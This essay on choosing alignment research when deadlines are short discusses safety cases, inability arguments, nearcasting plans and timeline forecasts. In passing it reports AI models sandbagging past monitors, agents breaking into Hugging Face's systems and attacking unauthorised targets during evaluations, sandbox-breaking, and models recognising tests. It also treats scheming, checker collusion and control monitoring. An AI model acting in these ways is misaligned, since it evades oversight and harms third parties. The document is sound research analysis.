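# Prioritizing alignment research with near-term payoff when deadlines may be short

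## Safety cases, inability arguments and the deadline they set

AI alignment research looks for ways to build AI systems that reliably do what their developers intend, and for evidence that a given system does so. Its competing research programmes range from work on the models companies sell today to theory that may take decades to mature. Researchers, money and computing power are scarce, so funders and laboratories have to choose among these programmes, and a good choice depends in part on when developers will need the results. Nobody knows that date, but it depends on how developers justify running their systems. While a system is weak, its developer can argue that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Once the system is too capable for that argument, the developer needs another reason to think it safe, and alignment research is one of the few things that could provide one.

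### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and makers of aircraft use them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the practice to the most capable general-purpose AI models. The developer states an objective, argues that the system meets it, supplies evidence and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. In the paper's example, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

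In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the possible arguments into four kinds and explain them with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who could not take the diamond even if nobody guarded it, just as the AI system lacks the capability to cause the harm. In a control argument, the robber is in jail, just as monitoring and restrictions keep a capable system from causing the harm, whatever it tries. In an alignment argument (which they call "trustworthiness"), the robber is free and able to steal but does not, just as the system could cause the harm but does not. In a deference argument, the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety, as a credible AI adviser might one day vouch for another AI system. They expect developers to rely on the four in roughly that order as systems grow more powerful.

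An alignment argument requires far more than an inability argument does. The developer has to test the system's behaviour reliably in a wide range of circumstances, and then give grounds for thinking the good behaviour will continue after release. The second part is difficult because millions of users will search for failures harder than any team of testers can, and some rare input that no tester tried may cause a disaster. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways around this problem, one of which is to show that the system is not merely faking good behaviour while it waits for an opportunity. In 2024 they thought both would probably need fundamental research advances, but a company could make inability arguments straight away.

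### How an inability argument lapses

A developer may fear that terrorists could use its model to make a biological weapon. It first asks a red team, a group that thinks like an attacker, how somebody could do this. Instead of testing the real task, the red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that any model capable of the real task should be able to do. One example from Clymer and colleagues is scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. The developer uses that score as the threshold and tries hard to get the model past it, including by fine-tuning it (training it further) on demonstrations by people who can do the task. If the model still falls short, the developer concludes that it could not give the terrorists the help they need.

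Failing a proxy task is much more informative than passing one. A model that can't do a necessary step can't do the whole task, but a model that can do the step may still be harmless, since answering questions about virology takes far less capability than building a weapon. So when a stronger model passes the threshold, the developer loses its reason for thinking the model safe, without learning that the model is dangerous. Developers then write harder proxy tasks and try again, but these get closer and closer to the harm itself, and eventually a model passes them too.

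The argument can also fail before any model crosses the threshold. After release, users find better prompts and build better software around a model, so Clymer and colleagues want the developer to show a margin of safety between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. The example case in Buhl and colleagues allows for one year of such improvements, after which the developer has to write a new case. A model can also sandbag, or underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes tests of the company's current flagship model, reports that Astra, when told to, could sandbag in ways that even monitors built to catch sandbagging missed. Fine-tuning remains a partial check, but a low score is weaker evidence of low capability when a model can do this.

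OpenAI's handling of cyberattack risk in 2026 shows the whole sequence. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if, with no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. In February OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, one level below Critical. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in the still unreleased Astra. The inability argument lapsed on that date, although OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra had the capability. It reached that conclusion by 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026).

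Much of the verdict rested on tests. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in Astra's training data, so it built a second set from flaws disclosed too recently to have been included. During that run, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then asked it to attack a widely used browser without hints. It had a working exploit after 29 hours, but the build turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. In tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, Astra broke real browsers, phones and cloud databases but no fully hardened target, so the verdict also involved some judgement.

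OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to "meets the threshold" in 25 days, and from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months. A research programme that takes three years to produce evidence a safety case can use would have had to begin long before the first warning.

### What developers still argue from inability in late 2026

Buhl and colleagues predicted in 2024 that early safety cases would rest on inability arguments, and that this could not last because systems would eventually cross the thresholds. They added that the other three kinds of argument lacked well-established methods and had not been stress-tested in the real world, and that the stakes would be higher by the time developers depended on them. Two years later, developers' own system cards and risk reports support much of this. These documents are less complete than a formal safety case, but they make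 it fairly clear which argument the developer relies on for which harm. The table compares OpenAI's card for Astra with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's two levels of chemical and biological capability.

| Harm | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Critical level reached; safeguards and alignment | Safeguards, plus no sign of novel offensive capability |
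| Known biological or chemical weapons | Treated as High; safeguards | Treated as CB-1; safeguards |
| Novel biological or chemical weapons | Inability | Inability (short of CB-2) |
| Acceleration of AI research | Inability | Inability |
| Misaligned action by the model | Alignment tests and monitoring | Limited covert capability, alignment evidence, mitigations |

OpenAI's claim about novel weapons is based on four tests in which the model has to predict biological measurements withheld from it. The three newest use unpublished experimental data. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. On a test of which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the measured results, against a threshold of 0.600. On a test of how well bat coronaviruses enter mammalian cells, the best version scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. The first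 margin is narrow, but the previous model scored 0.529, so this capability did not improve between the two models. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and acknowledges that three of the four were difficult to set.

OpenAI's evidence on AI research includes a set of real bugs from its own experiments that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, which is still below the company's threshold for High.

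Anthropic's inability claims have a smaller margin. In November it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again judged that the model fell short of CB-2. The *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Mythos 5.1 defines that level as functionally replacing the rare experts whose scarcity holds back novel weapons. According to the new card, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, expert teams used the model on demanding design exercises, and graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi accepts the verdict but complains that Anthropic never specified what number would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because without a numerical threshold set in advance, nobody can tell when the inability argument no longer holds.

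On AI research, thezvi rejects Anthropic's verdict outright. The relevant test in the Opus 5.5 card is whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's development. A few days before thezvi's post, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. METR's figure concerns a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability, so it doesn't show that the released model meets the threshold. But with the threshold at 2, that estimate leaves almost no margin of safety.

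Inability arguments matter least for misalignment risk, though they still play a part. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Until this summer the rating was "very low", but the company raised it after disclosing incidents of bad behaviour by its models during cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, starts with an inability claim, that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities (roughly, the capacity to do harm without anybody noticing). It then makes two claims about the models' dispositions, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm and that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. Anthropic bases the second claim on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, what it knows of how it trained these models, and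 its direct assessment of their alignment. The report turns next to monitoring and other mitigations. It lists as a limitation that covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, or may change suddenly with scale. In either case, the argument would depend much more on the claims about disposition.

The rating for Mythos 5.2 stayed at "low". Anthropic draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The article also notes that suspicion of being tested appeared in the model's outputs more often than in those of any other recent Claude model, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

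OpenAI gives no comparable rating. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as a further layer. Most of its evidence for Astra's alignment is comparative. For example, when the company replayed 54,218 tasks from its own engineers, its monitor raised 34 serious flags against Astra and 73 against the previous model. That is real progress, but a comparison with the previous model does not set an upper limit on the risk. The previous model itself attacked unauthorised targets in more than half of the runs of one deliberately hard test with its production safeguards off.

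### Why the deadline probably comes before transformative AI

Here, "the deadline" means the date when inability arguments stop holding for a developer's strongest models, so the developer needs other evidence. A deadline differs from a timeline, which is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level, such as fully automating AI research. Many timelines concern transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilization as much as the industrial revolution did.

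The deadline probably comes before AI transforms the economy, because invalidating an inability argument takes far less capability. Clymer and colleagues give inability arguments their lowest mark for scalability for this reason. A system that could do half of the cognitive work in a large economy, weighted by economic value, would very likely have already gained some dangerous capability, such as earning enough money on the internet to keep itself running and spread. Astra fits this pattern, since OpenAI places it at the highest level for cyberattack but below the second-highest for speeding up AI research. The need for a margin of safety makes the deadline even earlier.

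So someone who expects transformative AI only in the 2040s can still face a deadline that is close or, for some harms, already past. Each kind of harm has its own deadline, and not all of these deadlines create a need for alignment research. When a developer can no longer argue that its model is unable to help terrorists build a weapon, it can fall back on refusing such requests and vetting customers. For cyber capability, OpenAI points out that a model at the Critical level could do serious harm through a malicious user or through its own unauthorized actions. Refusals and vetting don't address the second danger, which OpenAI notes exists inside the company before any customer uses the model.

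The order could matter less than this suggests. If AI systems took over AI research abruptly, the remaining deadlines and the arrival of transformative AI might fall within months of each other. A developer might also be able to defend a narrower inability claim for some years, for example that its models cannot yet sabotage its work without being caught. Research with a long lead time has to start before forecasters settle how likely each possible date is.

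That distinguishes near-term research agendas from foundational ones. A near-term agenda works on current architectures and could yield safety-case evidence within a few years. One example is testing models with planted temptations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then built a test that puts an unauthorised shortcut next to a nearly impossible task, and published results with Astra on 3 September. A foundational agenda seeks theory or new methods that its proponents expect to be useful only after many years of human work. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge, for example, want a dependable way to find out whether a system internally represents its own actions as safe, even when its statements can't be trusted.

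When the deadline may be near, a natural rule of thumb is to favour methods that work on current architectures and could yield usable safety-case evidence within a few years. But those methods may stop working on the more capable systems that most need an alignment argument, and by then it would be too late to start the foundational work that might have replaced them.

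## Nearcasting: planning for advanced AI built soon with present methods

Nearcasting is a way of planning research without knowing when the deadline will come. The planner supposes that developers build transformative AI soon, in a world much like today's, and works out what those developers would need. The planner then asks how the answer would change if events went differently.

### Karnofsky's method

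Holden Karnofsky introduced the method in *AI Strategy Nearcasting* (2022) because he found it hard to tell which grants would help. He was helping run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and believed that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. But an action that helps in one future can do harm in another. For example, helping a careful company build AI faster looks wise if the main danger is that a careless rival gets there first, but unwise if the main danger is the race itself. He also could not settle how serious the threat from misaligned AI was when the technology might be decades away and take any form.

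Karnofsky defines nearcasting as answering the big strategic questions about transformative AI as if the key events happened in a world otherwise much like today's. In one version, developers build transformative AI soon, using the methods laboratories already focus on. He adapted the name from nowcasting. For example, during American election campaigns, the website FiveThirtyEight estimated who would win if the vote were held that day, which is easier than predicting the result months ahead. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes nearcasting more simply as starting with the situation that is closest to today and easiest to picture, then asking how that picture might be wrong.

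In his own scenario, the leaders of a fictional company called Magma have good reason to think that within about a year they could build AI capable of automating much of science and technology. They would train it by "human feedback on diverse tasks". Roughly, people would give the system a thumbs up or down on a huge variety of work until it became very good at earning approval. Magma can hold a system back for six to 24 months to make it safer without worrying that a competitor will release a similar, less safe one. Otherwise the world has changed little since 2022. Nobody can say much about what goes on inside a model, and the economy is not yet growing explosively.

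Karnofsky started with the early case partly because it is easier to imagine and partly because planning ahead is especially valuable there. If transformative AI comes soon, present conditions are more likely to still hold, and people will have the least time to react. He also hoped planners would repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how their conclusions changed.

### From the scenario to a list of research

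In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Karnofsky put himself in Magma's position. If Magma deploys a misaligned system, it may cause the catastrophe itself, but if it waits too long, somebody less careful may do so. Its systems therefore need to be not perfect but safe enough to help with further alignment research and with defence against other people's dangerous AI.

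The next step is to list the tools Magma could have ready in the time available, and to ask how each might fail. The failures then suggest what to study today. Worked through for five kinds of tool, the procedure gives something like this:

| Tool | How it could fail | Research it suggests now |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance for human judges | The system learns to produce work that fools the assisted judge | Plant known errors and measure how many judges find |
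| AI systems that check one another | The checkers cooperate against the humans | Give models chances to collude and see if they take them |
| Reading a model's internal states | Training against the readings teaches the model to hide | Compare readings before and after such training |
| Training on inputs that provoke bad behaviour | The model learns to recognise tests and behaves well only there | Measure and reduce evaluation awareness |
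| Deliberately limited systems | They are too weak to be useful, so people remove the limits | Find out which limits cost little |

Karnofsky concluded that the risk in this scenario was serious but not inevitable. A later conference talk, *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, follows the same order. The speaker, who borrows heavily from Karnofsky's writing, starts with the techniques developers would use in practice if they tried to do a fairly good job fairly soon. He then considers how those techniques might fail and uses the exercise to judge research directions.

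Nearcasting is a good way to choose among near-term agendas, but it can't show that they deserve priority over foundational ones. Research that would take 15 years never gets onto Magma's list of tools, whatever its merits, because Magma has at most two or three years. So a funder who runs a nearcast learns which near-term projects look best, but not how much of the budget they should get.

### How the 2022 scenario compares with 2026

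Karnofsky's assumption about training has held up fairly well. Developers still train large neural networks by trial and error, but much of the feedback no longer comes from people. Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning with automatic scoring, in which a program checks whether code runs or an answer is correct. This training rewards a model less for pleasing human judges and more for tricking the scoring program. The nearcast's broad worry still applies, but research on models deceiving human judges now addresses a smaller part of it.

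He was too pessimistic about how much developers would be able to see. Current models write out long chains of reasoning before they act, and other models can check these for signs of trouble. Magma, the developer in his 2022 scenario, had no such reasoning to check. The checks are useful only if the written reasoning reflects the real reasons for what the model does, which can't be taken for granted.

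The assumption about Magma's lead looks weakest. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are so close in capability that neither company could count on holding a model back for six months without the other releasing something similar. Karnofsky said his scenario depended on the closest competitors either lagging behind or being equally cautious. A joint delay would still meet that condition, but one company delaying alone probably wouldn't.

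The scenario also assumes a single moment of decision, when a transformative system is within reach and the world is otherwise unchanged. Karnofsky thought the more realistic situation might be a company deciding for the twentieth time that year whether to ship a system slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous than the last. Events so far have been closer to this. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic describes a gradual change, and inability arguments have stopped holding for one harm at a time.

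Both differences affect the choice of research. If developers have no long pause in which to apply special measures, a safety method has to fit into an ordinary release schedule and require little enough work to repeat for every release. A technique that needs a year of careful work on each model would not suit OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026, though it would have suited Magma.

### Hobbhahn's plan for 2027

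By January 2025 some researchers thought advanced AI would arrive about as soon as nearcasting assumes. Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he asked what he would tell a laboratory that fully believed it would build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI as capable as people across most mental work) by 2027. The laboratory would carry out his plan but accept no more than three months of delay. He considered existing lists, including Karnofsky's, insufficient for the stakes, and said his own post was low-effort and meant to provoke better ones.

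He forecast that in 2026 AI would reliably do machine-learning engineering tasks that take a person eight hours, and would sometimes produce research good enough for a leading conference. In 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a laboratory with no loss of capability, and by 2028 companies would run between ten thousand and a million such AI researchers. These were his median dates, but he thought that anyone who gave such a schedule more than a 10% chance should want a plan for it. Astra's results on bugs from OpenAI's own experiments suggest that the engineering part of the 2026 forecast was close to correct. They provide much less evidence about whether an AI can replace a top researcher in 2027.

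Hobbhahn names two minimum requirements for developers. The first is security good enough that no outsider can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the model can't copy itself out. He asks for at least the second-highest level on a published five-level scale by the time AI can replace a top researcher. Without such security, a thief could run the model with none of the developer's safeguards, and most alignment work on it would be wasted. The second is that the first AI to speed up alignment research greatly, perhaps tenfold, must not successfully scheme, which means secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Developers can meet this requirement by building a system that doesn't scheme or by catching and blocking one that does. He sets the minimum there because he expects developers to hand that system much of the work of making its successors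 safe.

He then assumes that interpretability and other ambitious research programmes produce no breakthrough, so developers work with improved versions of existing tools. He also assumes that the architecture stays roughly the same, although models' written reasoning may stop being readable, and that governments pass no major laws and sign no major treaties.

The plan has two layers. The top layer contains the work Hobbhahn considers indispensable:

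- **Readable reasoning.** Developers should keep models reasoning in language that people can follow and that reflects the real causes of their actions. He would accept double the running cost for this in ordinary uses, and five times the cost where the stakes are high.
- **Monitoring.** Smaller models and simple detectors attached to a model's internals should watch constantly for scheming, power-seeking and similar behaviour, starting with the agents a company uses inside its own walls.
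- **Control.** Developers should design safeguards on the assumption that the model is scheming and that its written reasoning doesn't reveal it. If readable reasoning disappears, control becomes the main defence and monitoring the backup. If it survives, the order is reversed.
- **A better understanding of scheming.** Researchers should find out when and how it develops. One of his suggestions is to search 100 million real model responses for examples.
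- **Evaluations and security.** Evaluations show whether the monitors and safeguards work, as well as what a model can do and tends to do. Some security measures take years to build, so companies have to start before they feel any need for them.

Hobbhahn's second layer includes better methods for training models to stay open to correction, continued work on interpretability and on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, more openness about companies' safety plans, and a stronger safety culture. He wants researchers to continue fundamental work, but he considers solving the fundamentals first "too risky of a bet" if two or three years are left.

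Hobbhahn first wrote that any plan without the whole top layer would very likely end in catastrophe. A reader objected that readable reasoning with good monitoring might be enough for the first research-accelerating system, even without further control measures. Hobbhahn agreed that he had overstated his claim, and said he meant that leaving out any part of the layer involves more risk than humanity should accept. The correction matters for budgeting, because items that lower the risk without being indispensable have to compete for the same researchers instead of being funded at any price.

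In his list of limitations, Hobbhahn also raises the question of whether the defences fail together. Suppose two monitors each miss one bad action in ten. If their failures are independent, the pair misses one in a hundred, but if both miss the same actions, the second monitor adds nothing. Hobbhahn didn't know which case was closer to the truth for simple internal detectors and monitors that read only outputs, and he asked for experiments to find out. He also noted that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might also be unwilling to pay double for readable reasoning.

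### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a much longer plan with no fixed date, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) address AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They are very uncertain when it will arrive but find it plausible that it will do so by 2030, so they conclude that a developer needs an "anytime" approach, one it could put into practice quickly whenever needed. Because new methods take time to mature, they focus on measures that fit into how developers already train and run models. They leave out more foundational research, though they grant that it might bring greater safety benefits.

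If powerful AI by 2030 is plausible, a developer with nothing ready by then is taking a reckless gamble. Every developer should therefore have an anytime approach, but it doesn't follow that such an approach should take up most of the world's alignment research. Shah and colleagues limit their paper in this way and don't claim that everyone else should do the same. A company that expects to build these systems also has a stronger duty to prepare for their early arrival than a university department or a foundation does.

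They rely on four assumptions besides the uncertain date. The most important for choosing research is that developers will continue to build frontier AI within the current paradigm, which they define broadly as learning and search with ever more computing power and data, helped by better algorithms. Their evidence is mostly the record so far. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year, and the most detailed analysis they cite found that a run using 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's would be technically feasible by 2030. They also see no mature rival approach, though they admit that one could still emerge.

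They may be wrong about the paradigm. If present methods stall before AI becomes dangerous, much of the research would lose its relevance, but there would also be less danger. If a different kind of AI replaces present methods, the danger would remain, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate, and they say they would have to reconsider the whole approach. An anytime plan therefore offers good protection if current methods produce advanced AI early, but little if other methods produce it later.

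Shah and colleagues also assume that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level. Human supervisors will eventually be unable to judge its work without help, so the plan includes using AI systems to help oversee other AI systems.

Their assumption about acceleration is that AI which automates research might improve AI faster and faster. They illustrate it with a standard growth model. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *I* the research effort that goes into improving it:

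$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the rate at which software improves, in proportion to its current level. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software gets better, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and θ is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power *c*, then the research effort is *I* = *cA*, because more efficient software gets more research out of the same machines. Substituting this gives

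$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\,1+\lambda-\beta}$$

When the ratio λ/β is above 1, the exponent on *A* is also above 1, and growth is faster than exponential. For computer chess, which has the best data, one estimate of the ratio is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which suggests that growth would slow down. The median estimates for some other kinds of software are above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The model ignores the computing power that experiments need, so it overestimates growth. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway growth is plausible enough to plan for.

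Finally, they assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities should not make large jumps as the inputs (computing power, data and research effort) increase gradually. This allows for an occasional surprising improvement if it is not too large and is confined to a narrow skill. They point out that large jumps are rare in the history of technology, and that researchers can predict scores on broad benchmarks to within about 20 percentage points when computing power grows tenfold.

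Much of the plan depends on continuity. It lets developers test their methods on each generation of models and discover mistaken assumptions before they become fatal. Safety measures also only have to cope with the next few generations, and research on more distant dangers, including superintelligence, can wait for better evidence. But the assumption is that progress is smooth relative to inputs rather than calendar time. If automated research multiplies the inputs, a smooth trend could still carry developers through several generations in months. OpenAI's short notice of Critical cyber capability, for example, is compatible with continuity in this sense. Shah and colleagues answer that AI must speed up safety research as well.

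One risk that Shah and colleagues deferred already needs another look. They set aside goal drift, the possibility that a model's aims change as it learns and reasons during use, partly because models seemed poor at learning new skills during use. They cited ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model had scored 97.5% on the original version. A high score doesn't show that a model's goals will drift, but Shah and colleagues had asked developers to watch this ability because the decision to defer the risk depended on it.

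A developer can also prepare for an early date without dropping long-term work. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this "anytime preparedness" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They run projects with different delivery dates in parallel, so that they can always offer the best result so far. In the short term, they plan to fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail that would estimate how likely a user's request is to lead to serious harm. In the long term, they want a new way of training AI from scratch that avoids the dangers they see in present methods, as part of a design for non-agentic AI called Scientist AI. They expect the guardrail to provide weaker assurance, but it may be all that is available when the risk arrives.

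This approach is a better example for a whole research field than DeepMind's scoping decision, because it doesn't treat the early date as a reason to set aside the later work. It doesn't settle how to divide money between the early and later work, and it works best when the early product helps with the later one. Bengio and colleagues would build the guardrail by adapting a current model and the long-term system from scratch, so some of the engineering may not carry over.

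### Objections and replies

Critics might say that the word "nearcasting" suggests more reliability than the method has. A nowcast uses this week's polls and can soon be checked against the election, whereas a nearcast relies on a planner's imagination and describes an event that will probably not happen in the way described. Karnofsky accepts most of this. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight, and thought its conclusions would be far less trustworthy than those of good natural science. But he replies that the evidence against thinking about hypothetical futures is weak, since past futurists rarely attached probabilities to their predictions, and that a planner can separate the robust features of a scenario from the incidental ones. Similarly, people can predict that the climate will warm over several decades without knowing whether it will rain next month.

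The 2022 scenario partly supports this reply. It was roughly right about training but wrong about the leader's freedom to delay, and anyone comparing it with the industry could see the error and correct the list of research. But it contains no probabilities, and while a nearcast can help researchers find untested tools, it is almost no help in estimating whether a plan will work.

The plans also leave out governments. One commenter described Hobbhahn's post as a plan for the case where governments don't get involved and technical tools have to do everything. The commenter suggested an alternative plan to show officials what dangerous models can do, prepare governments for emergencies, and work out in advance what the trailing companies should do if one laboratory pulls far ahead. The commenter thought the objection that governments are unlikely to act in time was very uncertain, since the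 attacks of 11 September 2001 and the release of ChatGPT had both quickly shifted officials' attention. Hobbhahn said he would love to see such a plan written out.

The omission is a choice about scope more than a belief that governments don't matter. Shah and colleagues describe technical work as only half of the picture, and Bengio and colleagues say that technical solutions can't deal with the risks alone. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky listed standards and monitoring as one of four parts of a playbook, together with alignment research, a careful AI laboratory and information security. Some of the alignment work a funder might support is useful for both technical safety and policy. For example, a convincing demonstration that a model schemes can persuade an official as well as test a monitor. But governments could also change the time available.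 If they imposed a delay of several years, the case for research with a long lead time would be stronger, and a plan that assumes a fixed delay of three months doesn't account for this.

The most serious objection is that a plan fitted to today's world may not fit 2035. By then developers may use different architectures, different companies may lead, and much of the work on today's models may be obsolete. Karnofsky replies that the nearcast is a starting point, and that planners should next ask which features of the future are likely to differ and repeat the exercise as the world changes. DeepMind similarly replies that continuity will give developers time to notice the change and adjust.

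This argument is convincing for plans, which people can rewrite in a few weeks, but much less so for research. If a theory takes ten years to develop and developers need it in 2035, researchers had to start in 2025, when every nearcast left it out. Redoing the nearcast in 2032 would show that the theory was missing, but three years would not be enough to develop it. How much a funder should spend now to avoid that depends on how likely the later dates are and how much the same researchers could achieve if the deadline came early.

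## Calculating what an agenda is worth when the deadline is uncertain

A funder can compare a two-year research project with a fifteen-year one by multiplying a few estimates. Nobody can make these estimates precisely, but the calculation is still useful because it separates how likely each deadline is from how much good anyone could do if that deadline were the true one. People who argue over short and long timelines often disagree about both at once.

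### The formula

Divide the future into periods in which the deadline might fall, and treat each period as a scenario *s*. The expected value *V* of starting an agenda now is

$$V = b \times \sum_s p(s)\,r(s)\,h(s)\,w(s)$$

where

- *p*(*s*) is the probability that the deadline falls in that period,
- *r*(*s*) is the chance that the research has produced usable results by then,
- *h*(*s*) is the chance that the results still hold for the AI systems of that time,
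- *w*(*s*) is leverage, or how much a unit of effort achieves if that scenario turns out to be the true one,
- *b* is the benefit of the results if they arrive in time and still hold.

A near-term agenda has a high *r* almost from the start, but its *h* falls as developers move away from today's architectures. A foundational agenda starts with an *r* close to zero, but its *h* should stay high if the theory doesn't depend on how particular models work. Supporters of foundational work usually claim a larger *b* as well, because a method that solves a problem is worth more than one that catches some of the failures.

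In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord considers whether he still has time to write another book. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting planning, the contract, writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for readers to take it up. Ord thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years. In the formula, *r* is therefore 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8. If *h* and *w* are 1 throughout, the book keeps 80% of its value. It is worth more than a project with an immediate effect if its benefit is more than 1.25 times as large.

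That is a small penalty, and Ord thinks people who work on AI risk tend to overestimate it. A person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so he guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for timelines. He lists foundational research, founding a field and training students among the kinds of work that can bring large benefits after some years.

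The penalty for slow work is larger if effort achieves more when timelines are short. Suppose effort achieves three times as much if transformative AI comes within five years. A project that pays off immediately is then worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 times its benefit, while the book is still worth 0.8 times its own. The book now keeps only 57% of the value of an immediate project with the same benefit, although the forecast hasn't changed. Ord acknowledges this effect. He expects AI safety to be more neglected now than later, and says that for some work this difference matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

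### What forecasters think about the dates

Ord's main claim is that everyone should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe almost all of the others are wrong. The individual forecasts are also much broader than the single years people quote from them. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, is known for short timelines because he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control within a few years. In the forecast of his that Ord reproduces, 2028 is the most likely single year for the milestone, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that it comes by then.

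Ryan Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, which develops ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. He gives the disagreement less weight, and says in a reply to Ord's post that deferring to other experts barely lengthens his own timelines. The table compares his forecast with Ord's and Kokotajlo's.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Early chance | Median | Late chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
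| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of technological progress | 10% within 3 years | 2038 | 10% after 100 years |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 27% by 2028 | 2030 | 10% after 2050 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | 25% within 2.5 years | About 5 years | Not given |

If leverage is equal, the median gives a quick way to estimate the value of a long project. On Ord's forecast, a project that takes 12 years has an even chance of finishing too late, which halves its expected value, so it needs twice the benefit to match one that delivers results immediately. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the same is true of a project that takes only four years.

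Newer forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo belongs to, are somewhat shorter. They concern an earlier milestone, the automated coder, which is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. These forecasts have moved a lot. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous model had. Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group shortened its forecasts slightly again.

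The August update includes a method simple enough to check by hand. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The method assumes that *u* − 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate, so the time until *u* reaches the level *u*\* of an automated coder is

$$T = d \, \log_2 \frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}$$

where *u*₀ is today's speed-up and *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder. These give about 21 months, or roughly May 2028. Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Today's speed-up matters much more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range from a METR study, as a rough lower bound, and with that figure the date moves to the spring of 2030. METR thinks its study underestimated the speed-up, because engineers who expected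 AI to help them were less willing to take part.

The group also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from the length of coding tasks that models can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence, since the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and one of them, Eli Lifland, had seen results from the simple version before he chose his inputs. Another forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was overconfident. He lowered the probability it gave him for an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

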